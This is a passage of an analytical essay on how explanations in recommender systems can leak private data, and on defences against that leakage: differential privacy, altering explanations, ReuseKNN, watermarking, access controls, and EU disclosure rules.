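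Such a test wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could put invented contributors with distinctive histories into the prompts, ask for recommendations with and without reasons, and count how often the reasons revealed items from a contributor's history that the recommendations alone didn't. They would also need to repeat the requests with those contributors removed, because a language model that has learned which films tend to go together will sometimes name the right one by chance.

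## Which defences carry over from classifiers to recommenders?

Training a recommender with differential privacy should protect its training data even when it explains its recommendations, provided the explanations use only the trained model and the recipient's own history. Many recommender explanations use more than that. Altering the explanations, the other main defence for classifiers, has had mixed results, and nobody appears to have tried it on a recommender. Researchers have also built defences specifically for recommenders, but nobody seems to have tested the ones described here against an attacker who could read explanations.

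### Protecting the training data

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a system produces. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a small chance that the protection fails. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

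The guarantee also covers anything computed from the model without using the data again. If D and D′ lead to almost the same distribution of models, they must also lead to almost the same distribution of explanations computed from those models alone.

For a recommender, we can write such an explanation as g(θ, h), where θ stands for the model's parameters and h for the recipient's history. Contributors' data affects the explanation only through θ. The guarantee therefore still protects contributors, but it doesn't protect h, which is a direct input to g.

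The guarantee fails if the explanation is g(θ, h, D), because the explanation then uses the raw interaction matrix directly. "William and Fred also bought this lens" reveals entries from the matrix however much noise the company added during training. Less obviously, a service may pick the film for a "because you watched X" line by comparing raw viewing counts, SPINRec samples real users' histories as baselines, and ACCENT calculates influence from training errors. Each of these methods would need its own protection.

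The company must also decide what counts as one record. If a record is a single interaction, the protection for a whole person is much weaker. With ε = 0.1 per film, the guarantee for someone with 95 films could be as loose as ε = 9.5.

### Private explanations

Some explanations have to be computed from private data. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) presents a method for protecting that data. To explain a classifier's decision about one case, the method gets the classifier's label for each record in a private set, then fits a simple linear model that gives the most weight to records near that case. It fits the linear model in small steps, adding noise at each one. On film reviews with ε = 0.1, the private explanations shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words with LIME's explanations.

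Each new explanation uses up part of a privacy budget, the total ε that the service allows. An adaptive version of the method makes the budget last longer. If a new case is very close to an earlier one, this version reuses the earlier explanation without using any of the budget. Otherwise it starts from a suitable earlier explanation and usually needs fewer noisy steps. In the experiments, it used most of its budget on roughly the first 100 queries. Once the budget runs out, the service can still build new explanations from the old ones, but they are less accurate.

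I doubt that this method would suit a large recommender. Patel and colleagues tested it on 4,500 queries per dataset, while a service with a million customers who each see ten explained rows a day produces ten million explanations daily. The data would also be less favourable. With n features and m records, the bound on the explanation's error grows in proportion to

√(n log m) / (mε)

The review data had 500 features and 8.8 million records. The full MovieLens 1M dataset has about 3,700 films and 6,000 users, so at the same ε the bound would be about 2,900 times larger. Training the recommender privately and computing every explanation from the model would probably make more sense, although each retraining on the same people's data would use more of the privacy budget.

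Private training also makes models less accurate. Patel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews:

| Privacy setting | Accuracy on new reviews |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 83.6% |
| ε = 10 | 81% |
| ε = 2 | 74% |
| ε = 0.5 | 52% |

At ε = 0.5, the classifier was barely more accurate than random guessing. A similar classifier of facial expressions relied on pixels scattered at random across an image, so an explanation of such a model can be faithful and still be useless.

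### Altering explanations to hide membership

An option that takes less work is to leave the model alone and change the explanation before showing it. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers. Where a method had adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. Otherwise, they limited extreme importance scores, set small ones to zero and added noise.

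The reported reductions in leakage range from 46.5% to 95%, where leakage is the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging one in every thousand images outside the training set. For one simple gradient-based explanation method on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 5.24% to 0.06%. For Anchors, which explains a decision with an if-then rule, it fell only from 43% to 20% on CIFAR-100.

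The reported loss of usefulness was at most 3.3% on average, but this figure doesn't show that people could still use the explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly, so a blank explanation would score perfectly. The defences also have no formal guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test altered explanations against a fixed attacker, while a real attacker could average many noisy explanations or change methods.

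DeepLeak also included a comparison with DP-SGD, in which private training on CIFAR-10 cut the leakage from SmoothGrad from 10.4% to 0.2%, but from ProtoDash only from 14.9% to 13.8%. ProtoDash explains a decision by selecting real examples from a dataset, so its explanations may bypass the model's protection. That can't be the whole reason, because Anchors doesn't return examples and also remained leaky (45.4% before and 41.8% after). The privacy setting was also loose, since at ε = 8 the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to identify over 99.9% of members at the same false-alarm rate.

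A service must protect all its outputs, not only the one that an earlier attack used. MemGuard, a defence for classifiers, adds noise to confidence scores to confuse membership attacks. According to Oksuz and colleagues, MemGuard does not protect explanations, so Liu and colleagues' attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with four explanation methods.

Popularity Randomization, Zhang and colleagues' defence for recommenders, has a similar gap. It gives newcomers random lists drawn from a larger pool of items, which weakened the team's own membership attack. When the pool was ten times as long as the list, the attack's performance fell by more than 12% for the item-based recommender, 33% for the latent factor model and 41% for NCF. However, newcomers see some less popular items, which they may like less.

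Explanations could undo Popularity Randomization. If members see "because you watched X" while newcomers see "popular this week", an attacker can use the headings to tell the two groups apart. To prevent this, the service would have to use the same kind of heading for both. Popularity Randomization also does not protect an established customer who opts out of training but still gets personal recommendations.

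### Protecting the recipient's history

Differential privacy is a poor way to hide the recipient's history from an onlooker, because an item-based explanation is meant to reveal part of that history. For recipients to be able to deny having watched the named item, the service would sometimes have to name one they had never watched. If it did this a quarter of the time, recipients would soon notice that some explanations were false.

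The practical defences are to reveal less in explanations or to control who can see them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations of classifier decisions as sensitive records, with login checks, encryption, minimal staff access, time limits on storage and logs of who opened them. These measures carry over well to recommenders. When a customer deletes a purchase, the service should also delete the stored explanations that name it.

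These defences don't help when a user shares a screenshot or someone else is looking at the screen. A service could hide explanations until the user taps them, or let users mark purchases that it must never mention. It could also leave the user's history out of the explanation, but participants in Feng and colleagues' study found such generic explanations less useful.

### Protecting other users

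*ReuseKNN* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to protect the neighbours in a user-based recommender without adding noise to everyone's data. To protect a neighbour's rating, the service tosses a coin. On heads, it uses the real rating, and on tails, it tosses again to choose between the real rating and a random one.

ReuseKNN reduces the number of people who need this protection. It gives priority to neighbours whose ratings can help with many predictions, so it uses fewer people's ratings overall. It adds noise only for people whose ratings it has used more than a set number of times (about 92 to 104 in the experiments).

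The table shows results for the version that protected the most people's data from frequent use. Error is the average difference between predicted and real ratings. Last.fm uses a scale of 1 to 1,000, and the other datasets use 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Users needing noise, standard method | Users needing noise, ReuseKNN | Error, standard method without noise | Error, noise for everyone | Error, ReuseKNN with noise |
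|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 80.4% | 24.1% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Douban films | 96.7% | 34.4% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Last.fm | 99.9% | 68.2% | 47.5 | 128.4 | 111.8 |
| Ciao films | 8.0% | 7.9% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Goodreads | 65.0% | 29.1% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On MovieLens, ReuseKNN added noise for far fewer people and lost no accuracy. On Last.fm, its error was still more than twice as large as without noise. Another version, which chooses reusable neighbours separately for each recipient, did better on Goodreads, with an error of 0.81.

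The privacy results are harder to interpret because Müllner and colleagues counted how often the recommender used people's unprotected ratings, rather than running an attack. The average on MovieLens fell from 331 uses to 31. But people below the threshold get no noise, and they may include the most exposed. For example, the one customer who links networking books to Indian music might influence very few recommendations, in which case ReuseKNN would use that person's real ratings. The noise also changes only the value of a rating, so it doesn't hide that somebody rated the item, which is what Abby learns from her recommendation.

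The coin tosses also give less protection than Müllner and colleagues report. Their value for ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. On a five-point scale, the tosses leave a real rating of 5 unchanged with probability 0.8 and turn a real rating of 1 into a 5 with probability 0.05. The ratio of these probabilities is 16, so by the standard definition ε is ln 16, or about 2.8.

An explanation could remove even that protection. Suppose the service shows a chart of the neighbours' ratings, like the one in Herlocker and colleagues' early study. If the chart uses the original ratings, the noise in the recommendation no longer protects them. The chart should use the noisy ratings, and the service should store these rather than generate new noise each time. Otherwise an attacker could reload the page repeatedly and work out the real rating from the one that appeared most often.

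Public related-items lists need a different defence, because attackers learn from how the lists change. A shop could update them weekly instead of daily, so that each change reflects more customers' purchases. This should make Calandrino and colleagues' attack harder, but the lists would be less current. It also wouldn't guarantee privacy for someone whose combination of purchases is very unusual.

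### Protecting the model

Differential privacy doesn't prevent an attacker from copying a model, because the attacker can still query it. Changing the model's explanations may help if this removes information the attacker needs. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which counterfactuals generated with differential privacy gave an extraction attack little advantage over having none. In another experiment, small changes to importance maps altered the accuracy of the stolen image classifiers by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.

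For a recommender, leaving out the attribution scores is probably better than adding noise to them. An explanation that names one past film gives an attacker much less information than a full set of scores, as the earlier example with films A, B and C showed. Most users would lose little. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that end users find explanations based on feature scores difficult to understand.

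A company can also try to make copies of its recommender traceable. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key and the user's history to label about a third of the catalogue "green". The recommender then slightly raises the scores of green items already near the top of the list, and raises them more when no item scores clearly above the rest. Only the owner can work out which items were green for each history and check whether a suspected copy recommends too many of them.

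If γ is the expected share of green items and p is their share among N recommendations, the test is

Z = (p − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N)

A value above 4 counts as evidence of copying.

The watermark had little effect on recommendation quality. On MovieLens, the share of users whose real next film appeared in the top ten fell from 27.23% to 27.19% for SASRec and from 27.6% to 26.3% for NARM. Copies made by an extraction attack kept the watermark, with Z values of 5.1 for BERT4Rec and 6.5 for SASRec. With the watermark, copies also agreed less with the original model. For SASRec, Agreement@10 was 0.33, compared with 0.42 without the watermark.

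The threshold of 4 looks unsafe. In the unwatermarked SASRec model, 33.93% of about 120,800 recommendations were green, compared with an expected 33%. The formula then gives a Z of about 6.9, so the test would wrongly flag this model. The formula assumes that recommendations are independent, but the same popular films appear on many lists and similar films tend to have the same colour, so an owner would need to compare the suspect model with several unwatermarked models. Some of the large Z values that Zhou and colleagues report do seem to come from comparisons with an unwatermarked model, but the evidence from the stolen copies is weaker than it looks.

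Nobody appears to have tested how the watermark interacts with explanations, but it could make counterfactual explanations misleading. The set of green items depends on the user's history, so removing a past film also changes which items get a boost. An explainer that reruns the whole recommender might then name a film that had nothing to do with the user's interest in the recommendation. The company could avoid this by explaining the scores from before the boost, but an attacker might use those explanations to build a copy with a weaker watermark.

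### What must a service disclose?

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change the parameters. A platform can do this with one general description for all users, without naming anything that a particular person has watched.

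Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which would normally include their viewing or purchase history. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, though a film recommendation would rarely qualify. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so a customer can't simply use this article to demand a neighbour's purchases.

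Allana and colleagues say the GDPR's rules on automated decisions helped create the demand for explainable AI. But those rules don't require a service to give a reason for every recommendation. A company that shows "because you watched X" usually does so by choice and has a lot of freedom over what the line reveals.

### What can a designer change?

The options below follow from how the attacks work. No published experiment seems to have compared them in a recommender.

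| Choice | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only the recipient's own items | Showing other people's purchases | Onlookers learning the recipient's history | Reasons based on friends or similar users |
| Set a minimum group size for counts | Statements that describe one person | Subtracting overlapping groups | Reasons for items with few buyers |
| Give coarser reasons, such as "because you like crime dramas" | Revealing exact titles | Revealing tastes, which may be sensitive too | Detail that helps them judge the recommendation |
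| Limit queries | Cheap copying from one account | Attackers with many accounts or stolen records | Some explanations, if they use the service heavily |
| Control access to explanations | Strangers and most staff reading them | Screenshots and misuse by authorised staff | Some convenience |

Naming only the recipient's items is a good default because it removes the most direct risk to contributors. Using a private model to choose the item would also reduce the risk that remained in Abby's example.

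Minimum group sizes are easier to defeat than they look. If a shop says "customers who bought this also bought" only when at least ten people bought both items, an attacker could buy both with nine fake accounts and wait for the line to appear, which would show that at least one other person had bought both. This would be easy on a site where people only rate or list things, but in a shop the attacker would have to pay for the items. Adding random noise to the counts would help, but enough noise to hide one person could make a count of ten almost meaningless, though it would be unnoticeable in a count of 2,000.

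Query limits protect less when each answer reveals more. Oksuz and colleagues note that an extraction attack with counterfactuals may need so few queries that it resembles normal use, and that an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. In a recommender, ordinary customers also request new lists frequently by scrolling. Limiting explanations separately would disrupt customers less than limiting recommendations, since most people probably don't need a reason for every item they scroll past.
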